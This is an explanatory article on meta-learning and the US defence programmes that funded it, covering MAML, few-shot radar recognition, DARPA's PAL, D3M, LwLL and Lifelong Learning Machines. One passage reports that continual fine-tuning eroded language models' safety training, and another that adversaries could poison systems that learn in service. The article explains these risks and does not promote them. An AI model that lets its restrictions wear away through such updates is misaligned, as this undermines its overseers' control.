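# Military and defence research into AI systems that learn to learn, and how it is governed

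## What is learning to learn, and why do armed forces want it?

Learning to learn, or meta-learning, is a branch of machine learning in which a system trains across many tasks so that it learns a new task faster or from less data. An ordinary machine-learning system, by contrast, improves at one task as it sees more examples of it. The idea goes back to 1987, when the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed neural networks that take their own internal settings as input and predict changes to them. Research on meta-learning grew quickly in the late 2010s.

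Armed forces pay for this work because much of what they want machines to recognise or do is rare, hidden or changing. The best-known funder is the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), part of the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, officially styled the Department of War since 2025). *DARPA's Role in Machine Learning* (Alspector and Dietterich, 2020) explains that a DARPA programme manager usually sets outside teams a technical challenge and a performance target, and lets them choose their methods. In 1971, for example, the agency gave teams five years to build a system that could understand connected speech from many speakers, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and fewer than 10% errors of meaning. Two teams at Carnegie Mellon University tried quite different designs. The Army Research Office, the Office of Naval Research and the Air Force Office of Scientific Research also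 fund research, mostly through grants for basic work at universities that is often years away from any piece of equipment.

### The inner loop and the outer loop

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights. To train one, a program runs examples through it and measures the error with a formula called the loss. The program then works out which small change to the weights would lower the loss fastest (the gradient), makes that change, and repeats. Engineers normally set everything else by hand before training starts, including the starting weights, the size of each step, the layout of the network and the loss formula.

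Meta-learning brings some of those choices under training as well. Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks*, describe it as two nested loops. The inner loop learns one task, such as telling two kinds of ship apart. The outer loop runs the inner loop on many tasks, measures how well each attempt turned out, and adjusts the way the inner loop learns. If ω stands for "how to learn" and θ for the weights, the outer loop looks for

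ω* = the ω that minimises Σᵢ L_outer(θᵢ(ω), held-back examples of task i),

where θᵢ(ω) is the set of weights that the inner loop reaches on the training examples of task i when it learns in the manner ω.

The outer loop scores each attempt on held-back examples that the inner loop has not seen, so it favours ways of learning that generalise rather than memorise. The inner loop cannot change ω while it runs.

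A way of learning that suits the practice tasks may not suit the real ones, especially when there were few practice tasks. Hospedales and colleagues call this weakness meta-overfitting. A system that has practised on a hundred kinds of truck may learn a new kind of truck quickly but learn a new kind of drone no faster than any other system.

### MAML and a worked example

The best-known method of the field's growth years is model-agnostic meta-learning, or MAML, which Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced with part of their funding from an Office of Naval Research award. In MAML the outer loop learns only the starting weights. It chooses the θ that achieves

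min over θ of Σᵢ Lᵢ(θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ)),

where Lᵢ is the loss on task i, ∇Lᵢ its gradient and α the size of a step. The expression in brackets is the set of weights after one step of ordinary learning, so the formula asks for the starting point with the lowest total loss after that step.

In each round of training, the program draws a batch of tasks. For each task, it uses a few examples to compute a gradient, then makes a trial copy of the weights updated by one gradient step. It tests each copy on fresh examples of the same task. Then it adds up the test losses and changes the original weights in the direction that would have reduced the sum.

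A model with a single weight, θ, can show what this does. Suppose task A has the loss ½θ², which is lowest at θ = 0, and task B has the loss ½·9(θ−10)², which is lowest at θ = 10. An error of the same size produces nine times as much loss on task B as on task A. The model may take one step of size 0.1 on whichever task it is given.

Ordinary joint training minimises the sum of the two losses before any step is taken. The slope of that sum is θ + 9(θ−10), which is zero at θ = 9. MAML minimises the sum of the losses after one step. On task A, the step takes θ to 0.9θ. On task B, which is steeper, it moves θ nine-tenths of the way to 10. The sum after the step is therefore 0.405θ² + 0.045(θ−10)², which is lowest at θ = 1.

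| Starting point | Total loss before the step | Weight after one step on A | Weight after one step on B | Total loss after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training, θ = 9 | 45 | 8.1 | 9.9 | 32.85 |
| Meta-learning, θ = 1 | 365 | 0.9 | 9.1 | 4.05 |

MAML starts the model close to the answer for task A, where progress is slow, because a single step covers most of the distance to the answer for task B. Its loss is about eight times higher than the other model's before the step and about eight times lower after it. An inspector who scored both models on the day of delivery would therefore pick the wrong one. This is a problem for test and evaluation, the formal process by which a defence ministry checks that a system works and is safe enough to field.

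Meta-learning's advantage lasts only while adaptation is short. After ten steps on each task, the totals are 4.92 for joint training and 0.06 for meta-learning, and after fifty steps both are close to zero. The starting point therefore matters little when there is plenty of data and time to adapt.

Real networks behave in a similar way. Finn and colleagues trained networks on pictures of 64 kinds of object, then tested whether they could tell apart five new kinds, given one labelled picture of each. Guessing would score 20%. A network with ordinary training followed by fine-tuning (further training on the new pictures) scored 28.9%, and one trained with MAML scored 48.7%. With five pictures of each kind, the scores were 49.8% and 63.1%, a smaller gap. In a simpler experiment, the tasks were sine waves of different heights and phases. Given five points on a new wave, the MAML network could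 reconstruct parts of the curve where it had no points, but a network with ordinary training on the same family of waves could not.

### Four related techniques

Few-shot learning means learning a task from a handful of examples, and meta-learning is one of several ways to do it. A common military test case is radar imaging, in which an aircraft or satellite builds a picture of the ground from radar echoes and software tries to name the vehicles in it. *General Feature Extraction In SAR Target Classification* (2025) used between one and a hundred labelled images per class from MSTAR, a standard public collection whose classes include the T-62 tank and the ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun. The network had learned general features of radar images without ever training on a military vehicle. A simple program then gave each new image the label of its nearest neighbours. This is few-shot learning without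 meta-learning, because the method has no outer loop. Images of one truck, the ZIL-131, formed a clean cluster, and a single labelled image can be enough for such a class. Images of the ZSU-23-4 formed several clusters, so that class needs more labelled images.

In lifelong learning, or continual learning, a system learns a sequence of tasks over its working life without losing the earlier ones. A radar recogniser, for example, must learn new types of vehicle and still recognise the old ones. *Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning For Efficient SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Karantaidis, Pantsios and colleagues, 2025) combines this with few-shot learning, so that the system learns each new type from only a few images. The method outperformed earlier ones on MSTAR, which the researchers take as a sign that it works in real-world conditions. That seems generous, since MSTAR is a fixed archive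 in which nobody was trying to hide the vehicles. Most lifelong learning is not meta-learning, because it has no outer loop that trains the learning process itself, though some researchers have combined the two.

Automated model-building, or AutoML, uses software to make choices that engineers would otherwise make, such as how many layers a network should have. A navy could use it to search for a sonar classifier small enough to run on a buoy's processor. AutoML overlaps with meta-learning when an outer loop trains the design along with the network, but plain trial and error over settings does not usually count as meta-learning. All of the searching can take place before delivery, so the resulting model need not change once it is in service.

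In-context learning means that a model adapts to examples or feedback in its input or memory while its weights stay the same. Goecks and Waytowich (2024), in *COA-GPT*, tried it at the US Army Research Laboratory for drawing up courses of action, which are plans that give every unit a task. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, a large language model, a prompt with extracts from military doctrine, the mission, the terrain and a list of forces. They also gave the model a commander's comments, which it used to rewrite the plan. They then tested each variant's plans in 50 runs of a modified version of the video game StarCraft II. The best variant scored 3.4% below a human expert but above earlier systems, one of which had needed training on 112,000 simulated battles. It also lost more of its own units than those systems did, perhaps because each unit got one order at the start and no correction during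 the fight.

Goecks and Waytowich present the ability to handle new forces and new terrain without retraining as a main benefit. The design allows this because those details are text in the prompt. However, their experiment covered one battle against a scripted enemy that held fixed positions and flew a fixed patrol, so it does not show how good the plans would be in other battles.

### Catastrophic forgetting

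A system that changes its weights in service is at risk of catastrophic forgetting, the loss of an earlier skill when a network trains on a new one. In the one-weight model, training on task A alone brings θ to 0, where the loss on task A is zero. Training next on task B alone moves θ to 10, where the loss on task A is 50. The second round of training does not include task A, so nothing keeps θ near 0. A large network has far more weights, but its tasks share them, so a change that helps with a new task can disturb the patterns that an old one depended on.

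*Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the classical remedies into four families. Replay mixes old examples, or imitations of them, into the new training. Gradient methods block changes in directions that would interfere with earlier tasks. Architectural methods reserve separate parts of the network for separate tasks. Regularisation adds a penalty for changing weights that mattered for earlier tasks. In the one-weight model, a penalty of ½θ² during training on task B stops the weight at 9, the same value joint training gives, and needs no data from task A. The loss on task A is still 40.5, because one weight cannot fit both tasks. A bigger network has more room for compromise. Replay poses a risk specific to military use, because an enemy may capture a drone and the old examples stored on it.

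Language models forget too. In one study reviewed by Hou and colleagues, successive rounds of fine-tuning reduced the knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension of models with one to seven billion weights, and the larger models lost more. In another, training on a series of new tasks weakened models' safety training as well as their general ability. Some of this loss is recoverable, because a model may keep the knowledge but stop applying it to the task. Even so, updating a model in the field could remove its restrictions as easily as its skills.

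### How a frozen model can still adapt

A frozen model's weights stay fixed after delivery, but the model can still adapt because its output also depends on its input, which can include instructions, examples and corrections. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) showed this with GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with 175 billion weights. With no change to its weights, GPT-3 scored 64.3% on a set of trivia questions when given only an instruction, 68.0% with one worked example in the prompt and 71.2% with several. The paper described this as meta-learning, with the long initial training as the outer loop and the processing of the prompt as the inner loop. *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) labels the loops the other way round. Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or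 recognises one from its training.

The effect is older than language models, and researchers were already studying it as "fixed-weight learning" in the early 1990s, according to *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025). The article also gives a reason why language models should be good at it. A model that predicts text word by word makes a guess, receives the correct word and then guesses the next one. Meta-learning requires this form of practice, and the internet supplies an enormous range of tasks.

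Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, show what happens in the arithmetic. In a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, a layer called attention mixes information from the surrounding text into a list of numbers, and the next layer multiplies that list by its weights W. Call the list *a* without the context and *c* with it. In the simplest case,

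Wc = (W + ΔW)a, where ΔW = W(c − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖².

The model with the context thus gives the same output as a slightly different model would give without it. The stored weights do not change, and the effect of ΔW disappears when the context is removed. The identity holds for any text, even nonsense, so it does not by itself show that the model learns anything useful. But Dherin and colleagues also analyse a simplified transformer with hand-picked weights, in which adding examples to the prompt has exactly the same effect as taking one gradient step on them, as MAML does in its inner step.

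Context can hold only a limited amount of what a system has learned, and models use it unevenly, depending on where in the text a fact appears. Summaries save space but lose detail. Hou and colleagues mention cases in which a summary dropped the reason for an earlier improvement and the system then undid the improvement. Outside memory helps, but the system has to retrieve the right item at the right time. People can read a prompt or a memory file and delete a bad entry, though, which they cannot easily do with weights. Leaving the weights alone may also make a system more stable. Van Duijn and colleagues caution that when results from use feed back into training, the two loops can disturb each other, and an agent that used to behave well may stop doing so without warning.

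### Why armed forces want systems that adapt

Civilian systems also meet conditions that their designers did not foresee, such as unusual weather, but a military opponent can study a classifier and deliberately try to fool it by repainting vehicles, putting out decoys or changing radio habits. DARPA says on the web page of its Lifelong Learning Machines programme, *L2M*, that fixed training is especially limiting for defence because military situations are unpredictable. Learning during use also creates a risk, since an opponent who knows that a system learns from what it sees can choose what to show it. When DARPA launched the programme, it asked in *Toward Machines that Improve with Experience* (2017) for learning within preset limits that the system could not override.

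Labelled data is scarce because nobody can photograph an enemy's newest vehicle from every angle, and labelling radar images takes costly expertise, as the review *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) notes. The few-shot experiment had about 9,000 MSTAR images in eight classes. ImageNet, the collection of ordinary photographs behind the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition, had 1.2 million in a thousand classes. This scarcity is a strong argument for meta-learning. It is a weak argument for learning after deployment, meaning any change in what a system has learned once it is in service, because a laboratory can do the few-shot learning beforehand and send out a frozen model.

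Cut communications make that harder. A device that relies on a distant data centre stops working when an enemy jams the link. The defence white paper *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) treats this danger as normal in contested places. The company paper *EdgeRunner 20B* (2025) adds that an enemy can also destroy the data centre, and offers a language model for military tasks that runs on the user's own device. But running a model locally is different from teaching it locally. A frozen model on a soldier's laptop can answer questions without a link. It needs a link, or some ability to learn on the spot, only if the world changes while the link is down. COA-GPT was also developed with broken communications in mind, but it relied on a model that OpenAI hosts and would have stopped working without a connection.

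Retraining also takes time. Offline retraining means updating a model away from the field, then testing and reissuing it. Hava Siegelmann, who managed the Lifelong Learning Machines programme, complained in the 2017 announcement that engineers had to take a system out of service and retrain it for every new kind of situation, an approach she called "just not scalable". *Hypnos* (2026) describes a similar problem for small devices. Offline retraining puts the device out of action whenever there is something new to learn, while learning on the device keeps it available but makes it forget more. Memory is part of the problem, because such a device may run on a few milliwatts of power. As a compromise, the paper proposes a device that makes light adjustments during the day and a charger with extra computing power that consolidates them overnight.

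*Continual Field-Adaptive Models (CFAMs) for Post-Deployment Physical AI* (2026) proposes a design for robots and drones that operate far from any data centre. A large core stays frozen, while a small added layer learns from new experience once the system has verified it. This confines forgetting to a part of the model that engineers can monitor, but the design depends heavily on the verification, which the machine has to do by itself.

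## Which American defence programmes have paid for it?

The publicly known American work on learning to learn has come mainly from a series of DARPA programmes that began in 2003. Most of them tried to reduce the training a system needs before it goes into service, by reusing earlier experience or by using fewer labelled examples. The oldest programme instead produced software that kept learning from its users, and it has the clearest record of military use.

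### Personalized Assistant that Learns (2003)

DARPA wanted its Personalized Assistant that Learns (PAL) programme to make decision-making at headquarters more efficient, so that commanders would need fewer staff and their command posts would be easier to move and harder to attack, according to DARPA's *Personal Assistant That Learns (PAL)*. The research institute SRI led one team, which built an assistant named CALO, and Carnegie Mellon University led the other, which built RADAR. PAL lasted five years, cost $150 million and involved more than 300 researchers from 22 institutions, according to SRI's *Artificial intelligence*.

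Most of PAL was not meta-learning in the strict sense, because its main methods had no outer loop, but it did transfer knowledge between tasks. Alspector and Dietterich explain that CALO used one program to predict which project an email belonged to and another to do the same for documents. If the user marked an email as part of Project K, its attachments probably belonged to Project K too, so the document program used them as new training examples. When that program then changed its prediction for another file, it passed the new prediction back to the email program. A busy user could therefore give one label instead of several, although a wrong label would presumably have spread in the same way.

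The part of PAL that reached the Army let users teach the software a routine. SRI's researchers had developed three ways of doing this, using a mix of demonstrations and spoken or written explanations. The combined system went into the Command Post of the Future, which shows commanders data from many feeds on one display. An officer could teach it the steps for preparing the morning briefing or setting up a standard report. DARPA credits PAL with more timely decisions every day around the world, but gives no figures for time saved or staff cut. This kind of learning was also unusually safe, because a user could watch the software carry out a procedure and see whether it had the steps right.

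PAL's best-known result is Siri, a civilian product. SRI created it by combining the idea of the office assistant with a separate project on mobile phone services, which had some backing from the phone industry, as Xconomy's *The Story of Siri, from Birth at SRI to Acquisition by Apple* (2010) recounts. SRI could do so because the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 gives universities, small businesses and non-profit organisations the rights to inventions they make with federal money. SRI turned Siri into a company in 2007, Apple bought it in April 2010, and it appeared on the iPhone in October 2011, according to SRI's *Siri*. The founders had meant users and businesses to teach Siri new procedures, but Alspector and Dietterich note that the product Apple shipped did less, and did it more reliably. It therefore largely lacked the teaching that the Army took up.

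### Transfer Learning (2005–2009)

The Transfer Learning programme funded research into whether practice on one task could speed up learning on another. UC Berkeley's *Effective Bayesian Transfer Learning* (2010) describes four years of work by one of the programme's teams, which included researchers at Stanford and MIT. The team said that building new training data was the most expensive and limiting part of deploying adaptive systems. It expected early applications in surveillance, robots and software that fills databases from ordinary text.

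The team had to pass a "go/no-go" test each year. The first-year target was a transfer ratio above ten. This ratio appears to compare how many examples of the new task a learner needs without and with earlier practice. A ratio of ten would mean that practice cut the number to a tenth. An infinite ratio would mean that a learner with practice needed no new examples to match one without it.

In one set of tests, MIT researchers taught a simulated robot to pick things up by imitating a person, and scored it by how often it chose the grasp a person had labelled as correct. In the table, "head start" is the practised robot's lead over a beginner before either had seen the new task, and "lasting gain" is its lead at the end.

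| Practice | New task | Transfer ratio | Head start (points) | Lasting gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One object in a fixed pose | Same object, new positions | Infinite | 78 | 0 |
| One object in a fixed pose | Same object, new positions and angles | Infinite | 76 | −0.4 |
| One boxy object | Other objects | Infinite | 48 | 2.2 |
| One barbell | Other objects | 3.4 | 41 | 1.5 |
| A hundred boxes | More complex objects | 13.8 | 60 | 2.1 |

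The robot met the target in every test except the one with the barbell. A barbell leads the robot to use grips that fail on other objects, while the grips that suit a box work on many. The infinite ratio in the top row means little, because the researchers had built the robot to describe objects without their position, and they themselves called that experiment "degenerate". The last column is more informative, as it shows that the beginner caught up or nearly did in every test, as in the one-weight example.

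In another of the team's tests, a vision system trained on synthetic pictures of chairs and real pictures taken from one angle, then had to recognise chairs in real pictures taken from a second angle. The ratio was 30.4 after ten of the new pictures and 5.2 after fifty, so whether the system would have met the first-year target depends on when the test stopped.

The choice of new tasks matters too. *The Case for Case-Based Transfer Learning* (Klenk, Aha and Molineaux, 2011) describes a test from the same period in which a program studied worked solutions to 20 physics problems and then tried new ones. In five of six categories, such as problems with different numbers or different everyday objects, it solved every problem at the first attempt. In the sixth, which required combining ideas from several solutions, it solved 75%. The examiners had produced all the problems by varying four basic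 types, so these high scores are weak evidence of how the program would do on an unfamiliar type.

UC Berkeley's team concluded that "Meta learning is crucial." A single practice task gives a learner little idea of which lessons will carry over, because two tasks can resemble each other in too many ways. Several practice tasks show which regularities tend to hold, so the learner can try those first. This argument for an outer loop came seven years before MAML and anticipated the later field. The team also concluded that transfer between distant tasks requires more general knowledge. A robot can get better at grasping, or at riding a bicycle, by adjusting low-level settings, but it would need something like a model of causes or of geometry to carry skill from one to the other.

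The programme's most lasting result may have been a by-product, an early demonstration of training neural networks on graphics processors. Andrew Ng's group at Stanford worked on "self-taught learning", in which a system finds general patterns in unlabelled data and then applies them to a task with labels. Patterns learned from news articles improved accuracy at sorting web pages and newsgroup posts by 10% to 30% on average. Developers of language models now follow the same order on a vastly larger scale. To train bigger networks, the group moved its calculations to graphics processors, which cut the time for one large model from two weeks to six hours. Alspector and Dietterich name these processors, larger datasets and better algorithms as the three causes of the deep-learning revolution. DARPA was one of several funders of the work behind that revolution.

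### Data-Driven Discovery of Models (2016)

DARPA (2016) announced Data-Driven Discovery of Models (D3M) as "machine learning for machine learning". The agency wanted people with no training in data science to be able to build predictive models for uses that included military planning, logistics and intelligence. To show how much labour modelling could involve, the announcement cited a block-by-block model of traffic in downtown Manhattan by researchers at New York University. Preparing the data took more than 60 person-months, and the modelling then took about 30 person-months of data scientists' time.

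D3M was a programme of automated model-building, or AutoML. Some teams contributed building blocks, such as a routine for filling in missing values or a type of classifier. Others wrote software that assembled the blocks into a complete model, or designed the screens for controlling that software. Assembly is difficult because there are so many possible combinations. With 22 blocks for cleaning data, 87 for transforming it and 44 classifiers, there are 84,216 ways to build even a simple three-step model for a table of data.

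Lopez, Lourenço and colleagues, in *AlphaD3M*, used meta-learning to narrow the search. Their system works in four steps:

1. It looks in a shared database of about 2.5 million past attempts on 600 datasets and picks out those that dealt with a similar task and similar data.
2. It takes the most successful attempts and reduces each to a pattern, such as "fill in missing values, then classify".
3. It estimates how strongly each building block goes with a good score, and tries the promising ones early.
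4. It searches for the best combination with a method adapted from AlphaZero, the game-playing program, treating each added block as a move, and then fine-tunes the best few results.

The database thus serves as the outer loop's experience. To see how much it helped, the researchers replaced the learned patterns with handwritten ones. In this small test, the system then failed to produce any working model on four of five datasets, because the handwritten patterns did not cover all the kinds of data in them.

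In the main comparison, eight systems, most of them from the programme, had an hour for each of 112 datasets. AlphaD3M found the best model or tied for it on 49. Its average rank was 2.85, barely ahead of the next two systems at 2.89 and 2.90. It did less well against tools from outside the programme, with an average rank of 3.64 on 39 ordinary tables of data, behind Auto-Sklearn (2.08), Amazon's AutoGluon (2.33) and H2O (3.08). The differences in accuracy were mostly small, and Auto-Sklearn may have had an unfair advantage because its meta-learning could have included some of the test data. D3M's distinctive achievement seems to be breadth. AlphaD3M handled 17 kinds of task, including video, audio and networks of relationships, while the rival tools handled two to six.

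DARPA also tested the teams four or five times a year on problems they had not seen before, according to the CMU Robotics Institute. One Carnegie Mellon researcher's software came top two years in a row, even though the other teams received her code after every round.

MIT's *The Human Data Interaction Project* (2021) gives the best public evidence of how widely people used the results. The team developed Featuretools, a free program that turns raw records into the summary figures a model needs, such as a customer's average purchase. Users had downloaded it 1.25 million times by November 2020. In three competitions with nearly 1,000 data scientists, its method reached on average 92% of the best human result and beat 615 teams. However, MIT had published the method in 2015 and called this comparison an "initial experiment", so the result may reflect what DARPA chose to fund more than what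 the funding added.

The uses MIT describes are civilian, such as detecting fraud at the bank BBVA and predicting late projects at the consulting firm Accenture. Lopez and colleagues sketch a security use, in which an analyst at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency looks for mentions of guns in reports of attacks on ships. With 1,400 labelled reports, the best model scored 0.90 out of 1 on a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, and 0.95 when the system could also learn from unlabelled reports. The reports are real, but the analyst is hypothetical, so the example is not evidence that the agency adopted the software.

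### Learning with Less Labels (2018)

D3M automated model selection but still needed labelled data. Wade Shen, who ran D3M at its launch, also led Learning with Less Labels (LwLL). DARPA's *Reducing the Data Demands of Smart Machines* (2018) introduced the programme, which aimed to cut the labelled data needed for a new model by a factor of a million. Shen named meta-learning among the methods he hoped to see. The programme's call for proposals, DARPA's *Learning with Less Labels (LwLL)* (2018), gives a reason for this aim that applies especially to defence. Companies get labels cheaply by paying crowds of people online, but this isn't possible for secret or sensitive images, which can cost 100 times as much to label and take 50 times as long.

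The call set out a 36-month programme with target scores for the halfway point and the end. Teams had to reach each score using no more than a stated number of labels.

| Task | Score | Labels allowed at 18 months | Labels allowed at 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the object in a picture | 97% | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Locating objects in a picture | 80% | 100,000 | 100 |
| Recognising an activity in video | 41% | No target | 1,000 |
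| Translating text | 47% | No target | 1,000 |

Teams also had to adapt an existing model to new conditions using 1,000 labels at the halfway point and 100 at the end. Another group of researchers was to work out mathematically the minimum number of labels a given problem could need.

The "million-fold" figure depends on the starting point. DARPA counted from the one to ten billion labelled examples that it considered typical for a deep neural network. But the image tests used ImageNet, and the final target of 1,000 labels was a cut of about 1,200-fold from that dataset. This was still severe, since it left one labelled image per class.

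Teams could also use as much unlabelled data as they liked, along with approved public datasets and existing models. "From scratch" therefore meant without labels for the new task, and a system could start with a great deal of general knowledge. DARPA promised the teams more than 400 earlier machine-learning problems to practise on, and an outer loop needs problems like these to learn from.

This allowance for existing models became more important as those models improved. Ravichandran, Lynch and colleagues (2024) note in *LEARN* that the best accuracy on mini-ImageNet, the few-shot picture test that Finn and colleagues had used for MAML, rose from 46.6% in 2016 to 95.3% in 2022. The whole field contributed to this progress, so it cannot be credited to one programme. Littman (2023) describes a similar shift in *Tasks Algorithmically Given Labels Established via Transferred Symbols (TAGLETS)*.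 His team first built a system that combined public collections of labelled data with many rough classifiers that suggested labels for new data. Its second-generation system, Alfred, grew out of work on large pre-trained models. By then the practical question had changed from how to learn with few labels to how best to use a model that had already learned a great deal.

LEARN is free software for running few-shot experiments on pictures and video, and its code is in a public repository named after DARPA. Its design closely matches the programme's tests. A model learns in a "base" stage, then moves to a different kind of image in an "adapt" stage, and receives more labels at each checkpoint. In one example, the model moves from photographs of aircraft carriers to clip art and sketches. DARPA had wanted systems to choose which examples a person should label, which could save many labels. LEARN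 can accommodate such a method, but by default it chooses examples at random.

The public documents are much clearer about the final targets than about whether any team met them. In March 2023, more than four years after the call for proposals, the Pentagon's office for operational testing listed the programme in DOT&E's *LwLL* (2023). The entry confirms that the programme produced usable software and research, and it repeats the million-fold aim. It gives no scores, so it does not show how close the programme came to 97% with 1,000 labels.

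### SAIL-ON and Shared-Experience Lifelong Learning

LwLL notified the system of each new task and supplied at least a few labels. Real conditions often change without notice. Alspector and Dietterich observe that existing methods work only in "closed worlds", where the situations a system meets resemble its training data, and they call dealing with surprises an important open problem. DARPA's programme on this problem is Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON). A system has to detect that the rules have changed, determine whether the change matters, and adjust. A few-shot learner that fails to detect the change gains nothing from its ability to learn quickly.

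This also makes progress hard to measure. A test of novelty works only if the developers don't know what the novelty will be, so evaluators have to invent surprises, and a good score on one set doesn't guarantee a good score on the next. Alspector and Dietterich list SAIL-ON among DARPA's efforts on AI safety, alongside its programmes on assurance and deception, but their article appeared in 2020, too early to report results.

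Shared-Experience Lifelong Learning followed DARPA's Lifelong Learning Machines programme. It studied groups of machines that each learn different things and pass on what they have learned. This is useful to the military because once one drone has learned to recognise a new decoy, the others should be able to learn it without being fooled first. Sending a compact lesson could also take less radio time than sending all the pictures behind it. But machines that share lessons can also share mistakes, so an enemy who misled one machine might mislead the whole group.

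Outside DARPA, the U.S. Air Force's AI Accelerator lists a project on few-shot and continual learning, according to the Air Force's *Few-Shot and Continual Learning* page. Other projects on the list cover subjects such as radio interference and the recovery of missing personnel.

### Grants, budgets and what they leave out

Some defence funding for the field is recorded in grant details and acknowledgements that are easy to overlook. One example is the Office of Naval Research award that supported MAML. In Alspector and Dietterich's article, the computer scientist Daphne Koller recalls that two DARPA programmes, Transfer Learning and one for finding links between people and organisations, supported her students' work on models that label a whole sequence or network at once, a method that later spread to language and biology. Lopez and colleagues acknowledge partial support from D3M and add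 that their opinions do not necessarily reflect DARPA's. Such acknowledgements show that defence money helped pay for the work, but not that a military sponsor chose the idea or used the result.

These sums are small compared with what large technology companies spend today. PAL's $150 million came to about $30 million a year, and SRI describes it as the largest known AI project in American history. In 2020 Alspector and Dietterich reported that DARPA would spend $2 billion on AI over five years, or about $400 million a year, under its AI Next initiative. Learning to learn was only one of the initiative's many subjects. The largest American technology companies each spend tens of billions of dollars a year on data centres and equipment, much of it for AI, and $40 billion would be a hundred times AI Next's yearly average.

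The comparison is imperfect because companies mostly buy computers to run products, while DARPA pays for research that may never lead to one. Small sums can matter a great deal at the research stage. To bring its assistant to consumers, Siri raised $24 million from investors, less than a sixth of what DARPA had already spent on PAL. Still, the gap between DARPA's spending and that of companies suggests that DARPA can no longer expect to lead in work that depends mainly on model size. Its advantage is more likely to be in problems that companies have little reason to solve, such as learning from data too secret to show to large numbers of people.

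Published budget lines give only a rough idea of what the Pentagon spends on this research, because the money sits in broad accounts called programme elements, each of which may cover many projects. The forms at the front of the two final reports show that Berkeley's work on Transfer Learning drew on element 62304E and MIT's work on D3M on element 62702E. Counting only one of these elements would miss the other programme, and adding up both would include much unrelated work. The call for proposals for LwLL set no figure for individual awards, which depended on the quality of the proposals and the funds available. Public accounts also do not itemise secret programmes, so any total for Pentagon spending on learning to learn would be a guess.

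A budget line also does not show whether anyone used the result. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, recommended that the Pentagon require DARPA to do more to assess whether its technology reached users. An assistant secretary of defence declined in August 2016, replying that DARPA's director already discussed the matter throughout a programme's life and that one of the agency's offices tracked the outcome. GAO closed the recommendation as not implemented. For programmes such as D3M, outsiders have to judge the return on the money largely from what the research teams publish, and download counts do not show whether users are military or commercial.

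## What did DARPA's Lifelong Learning Machines programme find?

DARPA's Lifelong Learning Machines programme (L2M) set out to build systems that keep learning while they work, without losing what they already know. Its teams made more progress on the first goal than on the second. Baker, New and colleagues (2023) analysed 18 versions of the teams' systems in *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems*. In 13 of them, learning one task gave the system a head start on another, but only three met the programme's standard for keeping old skills.

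### The programme and its five teams

DARPA announced L2M in 2017 and had chosen its research teams by May 2018, according to DARPA's *Researchers Selected to Develop Novel Approaches to Lifelong Machine Learning* (2018). Teledyne Scientific held its contract from March 2018 to March 2022, as Aguilar-Simon, Brna and colleagues (2022) record in the company's final report, *Adaptive Learning Through Active Neuromodulation (ALAN)*. DARPA now lists the programme as complete.

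One branch of L2M built working systems, and the other looked for ideas in biology. For example, a team at the University of California, Irvine, studied how the brain's hippocampus and cortex divide the work of memory. By March 2019 the programme was supporting 30 groups, according to DARPA's *Progress on Lifelong Learning Machines Shows Potential for Bio-Inspired Algorithms* (2019). One of them, at the University of Southern California, had built a robotic limb with animal-like tendons. After five minutes of random movement, the limb could learn a walking task on its own and recover when something upset its balance.

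In the second phase, some of the groups combined into five larger teams. Each team built one system and tested it in its own simulator.

| Team leader | Simulator | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| University of Pennsylvania | AI Habitat, realistic home interiors | Recognise or find furniture and plumbing fixtures |
| Teledyne | AirSim, a drone simulator | Recognise emergency vehicles and traffic equipment from the air |
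| HRL Laboratories | CARLA, a driving simulator | Drive a car, and a motorcycle in the correct or the opposite lane |
| Argonne National Laboratory | L2Explorer, an open world | Identify targets, navigate past distractions, gather resources |
| SRI | StarCraft II, a strategy game | Collect resources, defeat large or small enemies |

Most of these tasks are civilian, but some of the teams had military uses in mind. In slides for DARPA's workshop *New Opportunities for Lifelong Learning Machines* (2021), SRI's team named command and surveillance as its focus and described an enemy who keeps changing tactics to avoid detection. It also noted that an F-16's airframe has a known life of 8,000 flying hours, while nobody can predict how long a fixed machine-learning model will stay useful.

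### Three conditions and five measures

Baker and colleagues set three conditions for lifelong learning, and a system can meet one but fail another. *Continuous learning* means the system learns from a stream of new and returning tasks and copes with noise and irrelevant information. *Transfer and adaptation* means it gets better, on average, at whatever task comes next. *Scalability* means it can keep learning over an arbitrarily long life with limited memory and time.

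To test for them, the teams ran each system through many "lifetimes". Each lifetime alternated between learning blocks, in which the system practised one task, and evaluation blocks, in which it took a test on every task with its weights frozen. In a "condensed" lifetime, each version of a task came up once, in a long block. In a "dispersed" lifetime, the same amount of practice was split into three shuffled rounds of shorter blocks, so the system had to switch more often.

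Five measures summarised the results. Two of them compare the system with a specialist, a similar system that learns only one task.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Performance maintenance | Later score on a task, minus the score just after the system last practised it | Above 0 |
| Forward transfer | Score on an unpractised task after learning a different one, divided by the score before | Above 1 |
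| Backward transfer | Score on a practised task after learning a different one, divided by the score before | Above 1 |
| Relative performance | Total score over all practice on a task, divided by a specialist's total for the same amount of practice | Above 1 |
| Sample efficiency | Peak score divided by the specialist's peak, times the specialist's practice to its peak divided by the system's | Above 1 |

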